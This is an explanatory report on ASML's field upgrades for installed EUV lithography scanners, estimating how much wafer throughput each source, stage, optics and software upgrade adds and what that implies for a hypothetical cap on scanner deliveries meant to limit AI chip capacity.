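# ASML's Field Upgrades for Installed EUV Scanners and What They Mean for a Cap on Deliveries

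## What a field upgrade is and why a delivery cap raises the question

Extreme ultraviolet (EUV) scanners use light with a wavelength of 13.5 nanometres to print the finest patterns of a computer chip onto a disc of silicon called a wafer. Only one company makes them, ASML, of Veldhoven in the Netherlands. ASML also sells field upgrades, which are new hardware or software that it installs on scanners already in customers' chip factories. Many of these upgrades let a scanner expose more wafers per hour, so a factory can raise its output without taking delivery of a new machine. A delivery cap, a hypothetical limit in an agreement or a law on how many new EUV scanners ASML may ship, would not by itself prevent such increases.

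### How a scanner prints a wafer

Chipmakers build a chip in layers. For each layer, they coat the wafer with a light-sensitive film called photoresist, project a pattern onto it, develop the film, and etch the pattern into the material beneath. ZEISS, the German company that makes the optics, compares the projection to showing a slide, but with an image smaller than the original. The cycle repeats up to a hundred times with different patterns. EUV scanners print only the most intricate layers. Older deep ultraviolet (DUV) machines, which use wavelengths of 193 nanometres and up, print the rest.

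Air and glass absorb EUV light, so the optical path runs through a vacuum and uses mirrors instead of lenses. Even the reticle (or mask), the plate that carries the pattern, is a mirror with absorbing material on top. Each mirror loses about 30 per cent of the light that reaches it, according to van Gerven (2017) in the Dutch trade magazine Bits&Chips. Four mirrors in a row pass on about a quarter of the light, and the full path has more than four.

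The main parts are described here in the order the light reaches them. In the light source, a powerful laser hits 50,000 tin droplets a second, striking each one twice, first to flatten it and then to turn it into a plasma that gives off EUV light. The collector, a large mirror inside the source, gathers that light and directs it into the scanner. The illuminator, another set of mirrors, shapes the beam and spreads it evenly over the reticle. The reticle stage carries the reticle through a narrow slit of light, which strikes only a strip of the pattern at any moment. The projection mirrors shrink the image and focus it on the wafer. The wafer stage moves the wafer in step with the reticle but in the opposite direction. It has two tables, so the machine can measure one wafer while it exposes another. The wafer handler, a robot, loads fresh wafers and removes exposed ones.

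One sweep through the slit prints one field, a rectangle of at most 26 by 33 millimetres. The stage then steps to the next field and the sweep repeats, almost 100 times per wafer according to ASML's *Mechanics & mechatronics*. No light falls on the wafer while the stage steps or while the scanner swaps wafers. Engineers call this overhead time, and it strongly affects what an upgrade can achieve.

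### The NXE models and their owners

ASML makes two lines of EUV scanner, which differ in numerical aperture, a measure of how much light the optics can collect and focus. The NXE line, called Low NA, has an aperture of 0.33. The newer EXE line, called High NA, has an aperture of 0.55 and prints finer detail, but ASML does not expect it to support high-volume manufacturing before 2027. Almost all of today's EUV output comes from NXE machines.

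The first of them, the NXE:3100, was a pre-production model with a smaller aperture of 0.25. ASML's *Making EUV* says the company shipped the first one to a Samsung research facility in South Korea in 2010. WikiChip, an online reference on semiconductors, counts six NXE:3100s in all. The NXE:3300B followed in 2013 and the NXE:3350B in 2015, again in small numbers. Four production models came next. The "nm" labels in the table are the industry's names for successive generations of processor ("logic") chips, and DRAM is the main type of computer memory.

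| Model | First shipped | Chips it serves |
|---|---|---|
| NXE:3400B | 2017 | 7 nm and 5 nm logic |
| NXE:3400C | 2019 | 7 nm and 5 nm logic |
| NXE:3600D | 2021 | 5 nm and 3 nm logic, leading-edge DRAM |
| NXE:3800E | 2024 | 2 nm logic, leading-edge DRAM |

Few companies can use such a machine. *EUV Industrialization*, a conference talk by ASML staff (Maas, Lercel and colleagues, 2023), includes a map of open and planned EUV factories. It shows the logic makers TSMC, Samsung and Intel, the memory makers SK Hynix and Micron, and the Japanese start-up Rapidus. It also shows research sites in Albany, New York, and Leuven, Belgium, but nothing in China. According to Tom's Hardware's *ASML's roadmap for chipmaking lithography tools examined*, ASML has never sold an EUV scanner there because American pressure has blocked such sales since 2019.

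Maas and colleagues counted 190 production-model EUV scanners shipped by the end of March 2023. Tom's Hardware reports 48 EUV shipments in 2025 and another 16 in the first quarter of 2026, a few of them High NA. These figures total about 250, which excludes shipments from April 2023 through December 2024.

### What "wafers per hour at 30 mJ/cm²" means

ASML rates each scanner by the number of wafers it can expose in an hour. The rating means little unless the dose stands beside it. Dose is the light energy that must reach each square centimetre of the wafer to expose the photoresist properly, in millijoules per square centimetre (mJ/cm²). With the same source, a higher dose takes longer to deliver, just as a photographer in dim light needs a longer exposure. In simplified form:

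wafers per hour = 3,600 ÷ (exposure time + overhead time)

Both times are in seconds per wafer. Exposure time rises in proportion to the dose and falls as the light gets stronger. Overhead time depends on the stages and the wafer handler, not on the dose.

Suppose a hypothetical scanner needs 12 seconds of light per wafer at 30 mJ/cm² and has 10 seconds of overhead. Each wafer takes 22 seconds, which gives 164 wafers per hour. At 20 mJ/cm² the light time drops to 8 seconds and the overhead stays at 10, so the same machine is rated at 200 wafers per hour, 22 per cent more. A reader can't convert one rating into the other by multiplying by 1.5, the ratio of the doses, because the true factor depends on how the cycle divides between light and overhead, which differs from model to model.

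Published throughput figures are comparable only if they assume the same dose. In January 2020, AnandTech's *ASML Ramps Up EUV Scanners Production* listed the NXE:3400C at more than 170 wafers per hour. The 2023 roadmap in Maas and colleagues' talk lists the same model at 135 and its successor, the 3600D, at 160. ASML's product page, *TWINSCAN NXE:3600D*, lists the 3600D's throughput as 15 to 20 per cent higher than the 3400C's at 30 mJ/cm², which is consistent with 135 but not with 170. Comparing AnandTech's 170 with the roadmap's 160 would wrongly suggest that the newer machine is slower. AnandTech gave no dose, but its figure was most likely for 20 mJ/cm², the usual reference at the time. The reference dose has risen over the years, from 10 mJ/cm² for the 3100 to 15 for the 3300B and 20 for the 3400B in WikiChip's figures, and ASML now rates the 3600D and 3800E at 30.

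ASML's specification for the 3800E also assumes 96 full fields on each wafer, which SemiWiki, a semiconductor industry site, describes as more typical of memory chips than of logic. It assumes a clean collector too, which a scanner in daily use will not have for long. The specification does not account for downtime. Around the start of 2021, SemiWiki put the availability of the 3400B, the share of time it was fit to run, at roughly 85 per cent.

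### Four kinds of work on an installed machine

ASML continues to work on a scanner long after delivery, and the four kinds of work it does have quite different effects on the scanner's output.

Repair restores a broken scanner to its previous condition without changing its rated throughput. But the speed of repairs affects how many hours a week the scanner runs, so a factory with quick repairs exposes more wafers than one with slow repairs and identical equipment.

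Replacing worn parts counters a slower kind of loss. The collector is the clearest example. Tin debris from the plasma threatens this mirror's surface, and a flow of gas carries much of the debris away, but the mirror still has to come out eventually. Bits&Chips' *Tracing the path of light through an EUV scanner* says that current sources typically run for well over a year before the collector needs swapping for a clean one. A fresh collector of the same type restores lost light but adds nothing beyond the original rating.

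Software updates are harder to classify. ASML's *Strategic report* for 2025 describes the company's scanners as a hybrid of hardware and software that could not print modern chips without the control code. An update may fix a fault or improve the alignment between layers. It may also let existing hardware run faster, in which case it counts as an upgrade, whatever it is called. Software also makes a limit harder to enforce, because no physical shipment crosses a border.

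The fourth kind, the paid productivity upgrade, is the only one meant to raise a machine's throughput above what it was when new. ASML sells these upgrades as productivity enhancement packages (PEPs), and its 2023 roadmap shows them alongside the new models. Its annual report refers to "upgrading older systems to improved models". The practice is nearly as old as the NXE line. According to WikiChip, the 3300B's light source began at 40 watts and could later reach 80, and the 3400B's went from 200 to 250.

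In practice, these kinds of work can overlap. Maas and colleagues report that ASML ran a 3600D at 185 wafers per hour, above its rating of 160, with a new, more reflective collector module. If ASML sends the new type when an old collector wears out, the customer gets maintenance and an upgrade in the same visit, and an inspector might see only a spare mirror on the invoice.

The 3800E also makes it harder to separate upgrades from deliveries. ASML shipped the first of these scanners in March 2024, rated at 195 wafers per hour, and promised a higher speed later, as Tom's Hardware's *ASML delivers 3rd generation EUV chipmaking tool for 2nm and beyond* reported at the time. In 2025 it began shipping the model at its full specification of 220 and upgrading machines already in customers' factories to match. Those upgrades were still under way as of its annual report. A count of deliveries would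 have recorded each early machine once, at the lower speed.

The company's accounts do not separate the four kinds either. In its results for the second quarter, ASML (2026) reported €2.76 billion of Installed Base Management sales, which it defines as "net service and field option sales". That figure includes repairs, parts and upgrades for both DUV and EUV machines. Regulators, however, have already tried to separate permitted work of this kind from forbidden work. Tom's Hardware reports that limits on ASML's servicing of machines in China forbid raising throughput by more than 1 per cent.

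### Why a cap on deliveries comes up at all

People who want to slow the growth of AI computing power look for a point in the supply chain where a limit would be simple to apply, and EUV scanners are an obvious candidate. VerWey's *Tracing the Emergence of Extreme Ultraviolet Lithography*, a case study for the Center for Security and Emerging Technology at Georgetown University, points out that all of the most advanced AI chips contain silicon patterned with EUV light. Epoch AI, which studies trends in AI, lists ASML's scanners among the main chokepoints in the supply of AI chips, together with TSMC's factories and high-bandwidth memory. ASML is the only seller, there are a handful of buyers, and a few hundred of the machines exist worldwide. Each is as big as a school bus, weighs around 200 tons and, in the case of the 3800E, costs roughly $180 million. A regulator could count these machines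 far more easily than chips or computer code.

A regulator, though, would want to limit how many wafers are exposed. The world's annual capacity to expose wafers is the number of scanners times the hours each one runs times the wafers it exposes per hour. A delivery cap affects only the number of scanners. If chipmakers owned 200 scanners and an upgrade made each one 10 per cent faster, the added capacity would equal that of 20 new machines at the old speed, with no new deliveries. Retirements would offset little of this gain if EUV scanners last as long as ASML's older machines have. About 95 per cent of the systems ASML has sold in the past 30 years are still in use.

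Unlike upgrades, spare parts and repairs add little to a scanner in good condition. But a fleet that stopped receiving replacement collector mirrors would lose light, and therefore throughput, within a couple of years. An authority that controlled service as well as deliveries would have much more power than one that only capped new machines, because it could shrink existing capacity as well as slow its growth.

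Anyone weighing a cap on deliveries needs to know how many wafers per hour each upgrade adds to a scanner that a chipmaker already owns. They also need to know whether a cap on new scanners would still limit leading-edge chip capacity if upgrades, spare parts and service contracts stayed unrestricted, or whether chipmakers would make up the missing capacity with the scanners they already have.

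## Engineering analysis: how source, stage and optics upgrades raise throughput

An upgrade can raise a scanner's throughput by putting the same dose on the wafer in less time, or by shortening the time that passes without light. The formula for throughput, with symbols in place of words and a second line for the exposure time, shows what each is worth:

W = 3,600 ÷ (E + O)

E = N × A × D ÷ (S × T)

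W is the number of wafers per hour. E is the exposure time and O the overhead time, both in seconds per wafer. N is the number of fields on the wafer, A the area of one field in square centimetres, and D the dose, here in joules per square centimetre. S is the power of the EUV light, in watts, where it passes from the source into the scanner. T is the fraction of that light that reaches the wafer after losses at the mirrors and the reticle.

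Exposing 96 full fields at 30 mJ/cm² takes about 25 joules per wafer (N × A × D). The customer's photoresist and pattern fix that amount, so ASML can only raise throughput by delivering the energy faster or by reducing the time the scanner spends not exposing the wafer.

In a model of EUV throughput that the chipmaker GlobalFoundries made before the technology went into mass production, overhead includes a delay for each die, another for each wafer and a third for each batch of wafers (Hosler, *Laser-produced plasma source productivity*). The delay between exposures matters most for an upgrade because it recurs many times on each wafer. Cutting it by ten milliseconds saves about a second per wafer, while the same cut to the wafer exchange saves only ten milliseconds.

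### How the seconds divide

Throughput ratings for one machine at two doses are enough to separate exposure time from overhead. ASML specifies the NXE:3400C at no less than 170 wafers per hour at 20 mJ/cm² and 135 at 30 mJ/cm², which correspond to cycles of 21.2 and 26.7 seconds per wafer. The extra 10 mJ/cm² adds 5.5 seconds, so exposure at 30 mJ/cm² takes about 16.5 seconds and overhead takes the remaining 10.2 seconds.

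Other ASML figures agree fairly well. *EUV-induced Hydrogen Plasma* (Van de Kerkhof, Yakunin and colleagues, 2021) describes a 250-watt source that fires for about 100 milliseconds per field, then pauses while the stage steps. Over 96 fields, that adds up to 9.6 seconds of light, compared with the 11 seconds implied by the 3400C's ratings at 20 mJ/cm². *High-NA EUV Progress and Outlook* (Van Schoot, 2021) projects that a Low NA scanner with a 500-watt source would process 145 wafers per hour at 44 mJ/cm² and 100 wafers per hour at 79 mJ/cm². The same subtraction gives 10.8 seconds of overhead.

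At 160 wafers per hour, the NXE:3600D takes 22.5 seconds per wafer. We can reasonably assume that 12 seconds of this is exposure and 10.5 is overhead, since 10.5 lies between the two overheads derived above. The true overhead may be slightly lower, because van Schoot lists "reduced wafer overhead" among the 3600D's improvements.

### More light from the source

Fomenkov (2019), in *EUV Source for Lithography in HVM*, gives the EUV power as proportional to three factors: the power of the carbon dioxide (CO2) laser, the share of its energy that the tin converts into usable EUV light, and the share of the output left after a reserve for dose control. The EUV power is also proportional to the collector's reflectivity. For a 250-watt source, Fomenkov lists 21.5 kilowatts of laser power on the droplets, 6 per cent conversion, 41 per cent reflectivity and a 10 per cent reserve. These figures multiply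 to about 475 watts, so nearly half the light must be lost elsewhere. Some presumably misses the collector, and the hydrogen gas in the vessel absorbs some.

Modest gains compound because the factors multiply. A laser with 20 per cent more power and a collector with 17 per cent higher reflectivity together yield 40 per cent more light.

The laser sends its beam through four amplifiers in a row. More amplification puts more power on the tin, but ASML also has to isolate the amplifiers from one another and keep the beam well focused. In Fomenkov's diagram, the laser stands on the floor below the clean room, and a beam line carries its light up to the vessel where the plasma forms. This layout makes upgrades easier because engineers can work on the laser without opening the scanner's optics.

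A higher droplet rate gives the laser more targets per second, but the droplets must also move faster to stay far enough apart. At 50,000 droplets a second and 80 metres per second, they are 1.6 millimetres apart. At 80,000 a second and the same speed, the gap would shrink to 1 millimetre, and each plasma would deform the droplets behind it. ASML widened the gap to 1.5 millimetres at the higher rate by pushing the tin through the nozzle at greater pressure, which implies a speed of about 120 metres per second. A higher rate therefore requires a droplet generator that can withstand the pressure and a laser that can keep up. Maas and colleagues report that faster, more frequent droplets also improved conversion by 10 per cent on the NXE:3800E's source.

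Better plasma control steadies the source's pulses and so gets more usable light out of the same laser and tin. Pulses vary in energy, so the controller holds back part of the source's power to correct the dose as the field passes under the slit. When the pulses are steadier, it can hold back less. Cutting that reserve from 10 to 5 per cent would put nearly 6 per cent more light on the wafer.

A collector mirror that reflects a tenth more light delivers a tenth more power, which alone would raise the assumed 3600D's throughput from 160 to 168 wafers per hour. Wear reduces reflectivity. Fomenkov puts the loss on the 3400B at 0.15 per cent of reflectivity per billion pulses, and the collector's life at more than 100 billion pulses. If the loss is steady, a collector loses 15 per cent after 100 billion pulses, which would lower the assumed 3600D's throughput to about 146 wafers per hour.

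These changes tend to be made together. More droplets and more laser power leave more tin and heat in the vessel. Hydrogen slows the tin ions and turns tin deposits into a gas that the pumps remove, but a stronger source needs more of this protection. The 3800E's new tin management system appears in the list of source changes, which suggests that ASML added it for this reason. In *High-power EUV light sources (>500w) for high throughput in next-generation EUV lithography*, Hummler (2024) attributes the 3800E's power of more than 500 watts to the droplet generator, laser, collector and plasma controls together.

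If such a set gives the assumed 3600D 40 per cent more power, exposure falls from 12 seconds to 8.6 while the overhead stays at 10.5. Throughput then rises by 18 per cent, to about 189 wafers per hour.

### Faster stages and wafer handling

Even those 189 wafers depend on how fast the stages move. The dose at any point on the wafer depends on how bright the slit is and how long the point spends under it, so if the light gets brighter, the stage has to move faster to keep the dose the same. In an abstract on the 3400B carried by the optics society SPIE, ASML engineers note that higher source power required "an associated increase of stage scan speeds".

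With 12 seconds of exposure over 96 fields, each field takes an eighth of a second, so the wafer stage covers 33 millimetres at about 26 centimetres per second. The optics shrink the pattern four times, so the reticle must travel four times as fast, at just over a metre per second. With 40 per cent more light, those speeds rise to 37 centimetres and about 1.5 metres per second. Once the stage reaches its limit, extra light doesn't raise throughput at that dose. Chen shows in *NXE:3400C (EUV) throughput vs. dose*, a thread on SemiWiki's forum, that the stage limits the 3400C's throughput at low doses and the source limits it at high ones.

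Throughput depends on the reticle stage's acceleration as well as its top speed. After each field the stage has to brake and accelerate in the opposite direction, which takes twice the scan speed divided by the acceleration. A source upgrade that raises scan speed by 40 per cent therefore makes each turn 40 per cent longer if the motors stay the same. The calculation above left this out, so 189 is somewhat too high. Doubling the acceleration at the same time would make each turn 30 per cent shorter than before the upgrade.

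ASML roughly doubled the wafer stage's acceleration for its High NA scanner. High NA optics print only half a field at a time, so a wafer needs 188 exposures, compared with 96 on a Low NA scanner. To keep throughput up, van Schoot's design called for about twice the acceleration in the wafer stage and four times in the reticle stage. ASML then put the stronger wafer stages into the NXE:3800E, according to van Gerven's *ASML's high-NA EUV technology is seeping into low-NA tools*.

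A faster exchange between wafers also saves time. The wafer stage has two tables, or chucks, so the scanner can measure the next wafer while exposing the current one. Measurement adds no time to the cycle if it finishes before the exposure does. Swapping the chucks does add time, and ASML sped up the swap on the 3600D.

The wafer handler also limits throughput, because a scanner cannot expose wafers faster than the handler supplies them. The handler has about 21 seconds per wafer at 170 wafers per hour and about 16 seconds at 220. ASML built a faster handler for the 3400C to support 170 or more wafers per hour, and another for the 3800E to support 220 or more. An owner who gives an old scanner more light and faster stages but keeps the old handler may find that wafers arrive too slowly to use the added speed.

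If the assumed 3600D gets the stronger source, and faster stages and handling also cut 3 seconds from its overhead, the cycle falls to 16.1 seconds and throughput rises by 64 wafers per hour, to about 224. The overhead cut alone would add 25 wafers per hour, for a total of 185, and the stronger source alone would add 29. The combined gain exceeds their sum because each second saved raises throughput more when the cycle is already short.

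### Optics, heat and the light that never arrives

Current scanners have four mirrors in the illuminator and six in the projection optics, according to *Can we improve the energy efficiency of EUV lithography?* (2024). Ten mirrors that each lose 30 per cent of the light pass on less than 3 per cent in total, before counting the loss at the reticle. Van de Kerkhof and colleagues' figures fit this, with 250 watts at the source falling to 50 at the reticle.

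Small gains in reflectivity therefore compound from mirror to mirror. If every mirror reflected 71 per cent of the light instead of 70, the wafer would receive 15 per cent more light from the same source. Removing one mirror would deliver 43 per cent more, since 1 ÷ 0.7 is 1.43. In *The High NA EUV exposure tool*, Van Schoot, Lok and colleagues describe a future illuminator with one mirror fewer, which ASML is developing with ZEISS for High NA machines. But these gains are hard to bring to installed scanners. Mirrors can't be recoated in place, so ASML would have to replace precisely aligned optics. It has mostly introduced better transmission with new models, such as the 3400C.

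Other optical upgrades let the scanner use a stronger source, although they add no light themselves. Mirrors heat up as they absorb light, which bends them slightly and shifts or blurs the image. A stronger source makes this worse. If the errors become too large, the chipmaker has to run at lower power or accept worse alignment between layers. For the 3800E, ASML added a reticle clamp that holds its temperature better and manipulators in the projection optics that counteract mirror heating. The 3600D had already received a local chiller for the reticle stage and a sensor that measures optical errors at several points of the slit in one scan.

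Chipmakers can also get more light to the wafer, or need less of it, without ASML working on the scanner. Many use a pellicle, a thin membrane that keeps particles off the reticle, and the light passes through it twice. Tom's Hardware reports that current pellicles transmit over 90 per cent of the light and carbon nanotube versions up to 97 per cent. Going from 90 to 97 per cent would raise transmission over the two passes from 81 to 94 per cent. If the 160 rating assumes no pellicle, the better membrane would raise the assumed 3600D's throughput from about 142 to 155 wafers per hour.

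A more sensitive photoresist raises throughput, as a stronger source does. Van Schoot reports that in ASML's tests of resists for contact holes, the required dose fell from 66 mJ/cm² in 2018 to 53 in 2021, while the holes became more uniform. On the assumed 3600D, that change would raise output by 16 per cent, from 98 to 114 wafers per hour. The dose can fall only so far, because a low dose delivers few photons per feature, and random variation then spoils some of the holes. Smaller features on newer chips can also raise the required dose. Still, neither a delivery cap nor a ban on field upgrades would stop gains from resists and pellicles.

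### What software can release

Software can use up safety margins that the hardware leaves, such as the reserve for dose control, but it can't make a laser or motor more powerful. If better control software cut the dose-control reserve from 10 to 5 per cent, the assumed 3600D would go from 160 to about 165 wafers per hour with no new parts.

The software can also correct for errors that would otherwise limit the source's power. EUV light heats the wafer as well as the mirrors, and the wafer expands, so the pattern lands slightly out of place. *GPU Acceleration of Real-Time Control Loops* (2019) describes a model that calculates the temperature across the wafer from the dose it has received, and then the resulting deformation, so that the scanner can compensate. Doing this in real time takes around 600 billion operations a second, and the researchers ran the model on ordinary commercial processors.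 Such an upgrade might consist of a computer and some code, but without it a stronger source could raise throughput while making alignment worse.

Stage movements offer a similar margin. Engineers can program quicker turns or a better order of moves if the motors, cooling and position sensors allow it. Outsiders can't easily judge how much of this margin remains on a given model, because ASML does not publish it. Depending on how close a factory already runs its scanners to the hardware's limits, a software update could raise throughput a good deal or hardly at all.

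### Why a stronger source gives less and less

The table shows wafers per hour for the assumed 3600D at 30 mJ/cm², with the original overhead and with 3 seconds less, assuming that the stages can move fast enough to use the available light.

| EUV power compared with the original | Overhead of 10.5 s | Overhead of 7.5 s |
|---|---|---|
| 1× | 160 | 185 |
| 1.4× | 189 | 224 |
| 2× | 218 | 267 |
| 3× | 248 | 313 |
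| 4× | 267 | 343 |

The first doubling of power adds 58 wafers per hour and the second adds 49, although the second requires twice as many extra watts. A scanner with 10.5 seconds of overhead per wafer can't exceed 343 wafers per hour, however powerful its source. Hosler's model also shows diminishing returns. Its index of how well EUV competes on cost, which depends on average wafers per day, rises by 84 per cent when source power doubles from 50 to 100 watts, but by 71 per cent when it doubles from 125 to 250.

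More source power raises throughput by a larger percentage at higher doses, because exposure then takes up more of the cycle. At 60 mJ/cm², 40 per cent more power raises the assumed 3600D's throughput from 104 to 130 wafers per hour, a gain of 25 per cent, compared with 18 per cent at 30 mJ/cm². Hosler assumed 40 mJ/cm² for real products. Chipmakers whose layers need higher doses may therefore gain more from a source upgrade than ASML's rating at 30 mJ/cm² suggests.

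### The NXE:3800E's bottom module

The 3800E shows how much of a large gain depends on overhead. It is rated at 60 wafers per hour more than the 3600D. The abstract by ASML's Hummler attributes the difference to source power, but ASML's *TWINSCAN NXE:3800E* says a new bottom module "was key to boosting productivity" and the stronger source "also contributed".

Van Schoot's projection implies an exposure time of 9.6 seconds per wafer at 30 mJ/cm² with a 500-watt source. With the old overhead of 10.8 seconds, the scanner would expose about 177 wafers per hour. That is far below the 3800E's 220, as is the 185 that ASML reached on a 3600D with the improved collector. To reach 220 with the same exposure time, overhead has to fall to about 6.8 seconds, so the 3800E must have cut it by roughly 4 seconds.

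The bottom module contains the faster wafer stages, the new wafer handler and other components that support the higher throughput. ASML uses the same module in its High NA machines. The 3800E's other improvements are in the top module, which contains the faster reticle stage; the middle module, which contains the projection optics with their heat correction; and the source, a separate unit that meets the scanner only at the point where the collector focuses the light.

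This layout makes some upgrades much easier than others. ASML can improve an older scanner's source while leaving the stages in place. To match the 3800E's overhead, it would have to replace the wafer stages and handler underneath the optics, and probably their electronics, cooling and software. The reticle stage would also need to be faster. ASML would then have to realign everything on a machine that places one layer over another to within about a nanometre. If it also replaced the source and fitted the heat correction, little of the older scanner's working machinery would remain.

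Such a conversion would also take the scanner out of production. No public figure exists for how long, but Tom's Hardware reports that assembling a High NA scanner on site takes six months and 250 engineers, according to Intel. Suppose a conversion took three months and raised a 3600D from 160 to 220 wafers per hour. The factory would then need eight months at the higher speed to make up the lost wafers. A chipmaker has little reason to accept that while new scanners are available, but it might under a delivery cap, so the difficulty of a conversion protects a cap less than it first appears to.

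No source establishes whether ASML would sell an upgrade that converts an older model into a 3800E. Its 2023 roadmap lists no such conversion, and the packages it shows for older NXE scanners reach at most 160 wafers per hour. This suggests ASML did not plan one at the time, though it doesn't prove that one is impossible.

The early 3800Es differed because they already had the new bottom module. Customers paid separately for the upgrade to 220 wafers per hour, as ASML's finance chief, Roger Dassen, explains in the company's *Earnings Call Transcript* (2025). Maas and colleagues had announced that the model would start with a source of about 400 watts. With 6.8 seconds of overhead, such a source would give about 192 wafers per hour, close to ASML's original rating of 195. The later upgrade was therefore probably mainly a source upgrade, and it could deliver its full benefit because the fast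 stages were already in place.

According to heise online's *EUV Lithography*, ASML's planned 1,000-watt source requires scanners that can withstand the extra power and move the reticle faster, and the company could not yet confirm whether it could upgrade existing machines.

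## Published specifications: how many wafers per hour each upgrade adds

ASML has published post-upgrade throughput figures for three of its four production EUV scanners, the NXE:3400B, 3400C and 3800E. Each upgrade whose scanner model is confirmed adds 10 to 25 wafers per hour, or 5 to 22 per cent. ASML's roadmaps list no productivity upgrade for the fourth scanner, the NXE:3600D, which was its standard EUV model from 2021 until 2024.

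### Matching the packages to the machines

ASML's June 2023 roadmap, which Maas and colleagues presented, lists three productivity enhancement packages (PEPs) but labels them only by the throughput a scanner reaches after each upgrade: 137, 145 and 160 wafers per hour. Van Schoot and colleagues used the same slide in their own talk.

ASML's *Form 6-K* (2024), a filing with the US Securities and Exchange Commission, reproduces a chart that ASML showed investors in November 2024. The chart lists the 3400B at 137 wafers per hour and the 3400C at 145, with a note that both figures include a PEP. Earlier roadmaps agree about the 3400C. *Technology Strategy to Drive Moore's Law into Next Decade* (van den Brink, 2021), an investor presentation by ASML's chief technology officer at the time, gives two figures for the model, 135 and 145. *High NA EUV* (van Schoot, 2022), a conference talk, gives the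 same two figures, and a footnote labels the higher one a "throughput upgrade".

The package that reaches 160 wafers per hour is probably for the 3400C. It must be for one of the two 3400 models, because the 3600D already runs at 160 when new. The 3400C is more likely because the roadmap lists this package alongside the one that reaches 145, and because the 3400C's wafer handler can already supply 170 wafers per hour. But ASML's chart still listed the 3400C at 145 seventeen months later, so ASML had probably not released the faster package by then and may have dropped it.

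The table gives throughput in wafers per hour.

| Model | As delivered | Upgrade | After upgrade | Gain | Dose (mJ/cm²) | Source and date |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| NXE:3400B | 112 | PEP | 137 | 25 (22%) | 30 | Maas and colleagues, June 2023; ASML, November 2024 |
| NXE:3400C | 135 | PEP | 145 | 10 (7%) | 30 | van den Brink, September 2021; ASML, November 2024 |
| NXE:3400C (probably) | 135 | Further PEP | 160 | 25 (19%) | 30 | Maas and colleagues, June 2023 |
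| NXE:3600D | 160 | None listed | – | – | 30 | ASML, November 2024 |
| NXE:3800E, early machines | 195 | To full specification | 220 | 25 (13%) | 30 | van Schoot, June 2022; Tom's Hardware, March 2024 |
| NXE:3800E | 220 | To 2026 specification | 230 | 10 (5%) | 30 (presumed) | Tom's Hardware, 2026 |

A 3400C that already had the 145 package would gain only 15 wafers per hour, or 10 per cent, from the upgrade to 160. An early 3800E that received both its upgrades would gain 35, or 18 per cent.

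The packages for the 3400 models make an older scanner roughly as fast as its successor, and no package makes a scanner as fast as one two generations newer. A 3400B with its PEP runs at 137 wafers per hour, slightly faster than a new 3400C. The 160 package would make a 3400C as fast as a new 3600D.

The 3400B's upgrade cuts the time per wafer from 32.1 seconds to 26.3, and the 3400C's cuts it from 26.7 to 24.8. ASML's roadmaps do not list the packages' contents, but the 3400C's two ratings at different doses allow an estimate of how much more light it would need. If its overhead stays at 10.2 seconds per wafer, it needs about 13 per cent more light to reach 145 wafers per hour and about 34 per cent more to reach 160. A modest improvement to the source could provide the first increase, but the second would need most of the improvement that separates the 3400C from the 3600D.

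These gains are small compared with a new scanner's output, but they add up across a fleet. Upgrading nine 3400Bs adds about as much capacity as one new 3800E, which processes 220 wafers per hour. The same gain takes 22 upgraded 3400Cs.

ASML also plans upgrade packages for its High NA line. The June 2023 roadmap includes one that raises the EXE:5000, the first High NA model, from 150 to 190 wafers per hour.

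### No listed package for the NXE:3600D

Every ASML roadmap from 2021 to 2024 lists the 3600D at 160 wafers per hour, and the investor chart marks PEPs on the two older models but not on the 3600D. The roadmap version that Tom's Hardware published in 2026 still lists the model at 160 or more.

This gap matters because ASML was shipping more scanners by the time the 3600D arrived. Maas and colleagues count 26 production-model EUV scanners shipped in 2019, 32 in 2020, 42 in 2021 and 54 in 2022. Many of the later machines must be 3600Ds, so a package for this model could add more total capacity than the packages for the 3400B and 3400C.

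The 3600D can run faster than its rating. By June 2022, ASML had run one at 178 wafers per hour in its own factory, according to van Schoot, and later reached 185 with the improved collector. A package that brought customers' machines to 185 would add 25 wafers per hour, or 16 per cent, to their rated speed. But the factory tests don't show that ASML sells such a package, or that a scanner could hold that speed for months in a customer's factory.

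In July 2026, ASML said it was continuing to "significantly expand our upgrade portfolio". Three months later, in ASML's *Q3 FY2026 Earnings Call Transcript* (2026), finance chief Roger Dassen said the company was "very aggressively developing upgrades" for installed machines. Neither statement names a model or gives a throughput, so a 3600D package may be in development, or ASML may already offer one to customers without publishing its specification.

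Any such package would probably leave a 3600D well below 220 wafers per hour, because without the 3800E's faster stages and handler, even 40 per cent more light would raise its speed to only about 189. It is therefore reasonable to use 185 as the upgraded speed of a 3600D in a calculation, as long as the reader knows that this is a test result, not a product specification.

### The NXE:3800E at 195, 220 and 230 wafers per hour

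ASML planned to sell the 3800E's throughput in stages well before the machine existed. Van den Brink's September 2021 roadmap lists it at more than 195 wafers per hour, and then 220 with an upgrade. The first machine reached a customer two and a half years later with the same figures.

The published specification was higher than the throughput of the machines that ASML was delivering. ASML's November 2024 presentation lists the 3800E at 220 wafers per hour and does not note that this requires an upgrade. But the same presentation gives its comparison of alignment between machines, measured as each one passed qualification at the factory, at a throughput of 195 wafers per hour. Multiplying 220 by the number of 3800Es then in use would have overstated their capacity by 13 per cent.

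The presentation also reports that at 220 wafers per hour, successive layers exposed on the same table of the wafer stage lined up to within 0.6 nanometres, against a limit of 0.8. Alignment matters for an upgrade because faster stages are harder to position, and misaligned layers reduce the number of working chips. ASML (2025) told investors in January 2025 that it had demonstrated the model's full specification in its factory, and deliveries at 220 wafers per hour followed that year.

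The figure rose again in 2026. After an update to ASML's roadmap, Tom's Hardware described the 3800E as delivering 195 wafers per hour and "upgradable to 230", although the table in the same article still lists 220 or more. Dassen confirmed the higher figure in October, when he referred to "the 230 wafers per hour that we have today".

Neither cited source explains how ASML gained the last 10 wafers per hour, but the change need not be large. The scanner takes 16.4 seconds per wafer at 220 wafers per hour and 15.7 seconds at 230. If the whole gain came from the light source, it would need about 8 per cent more power. If it came from the stages, they would have to save about 7 milliseconds on each of the 96 fields. A software change alone might be enough in either case.

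The 3800E's two upgrades also show that a machine's published specification is a poor guide to its final throughput. The 2021 roadmap stopped at 220 wafers per hour, and ASML exceeded that rate within about a year of shipping the first machines that reached it. ASML expects its EUV scanners to last more than 20 years, so a 3800E delivered in 2024 could receive several more upgrades.

### The next models as a ceiling

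ASML often develops a technology for a new scanner and later offers it for older ones, so new models give a rough idea of how much upgrades might eventually improve the 3800E. But each step on the roadmap depends on different hardware, and some of it will be much easier to fit to an existing machine than the rest.

Dassen said the next model, the NXE:3800F, would process 260 wafers per hour, which is 30 (13 per cent) more than the 3800E's current 230. He said ASML would introduce it in small quantities in 2027 and that it would have a real effect on customers' capacity from 2028.

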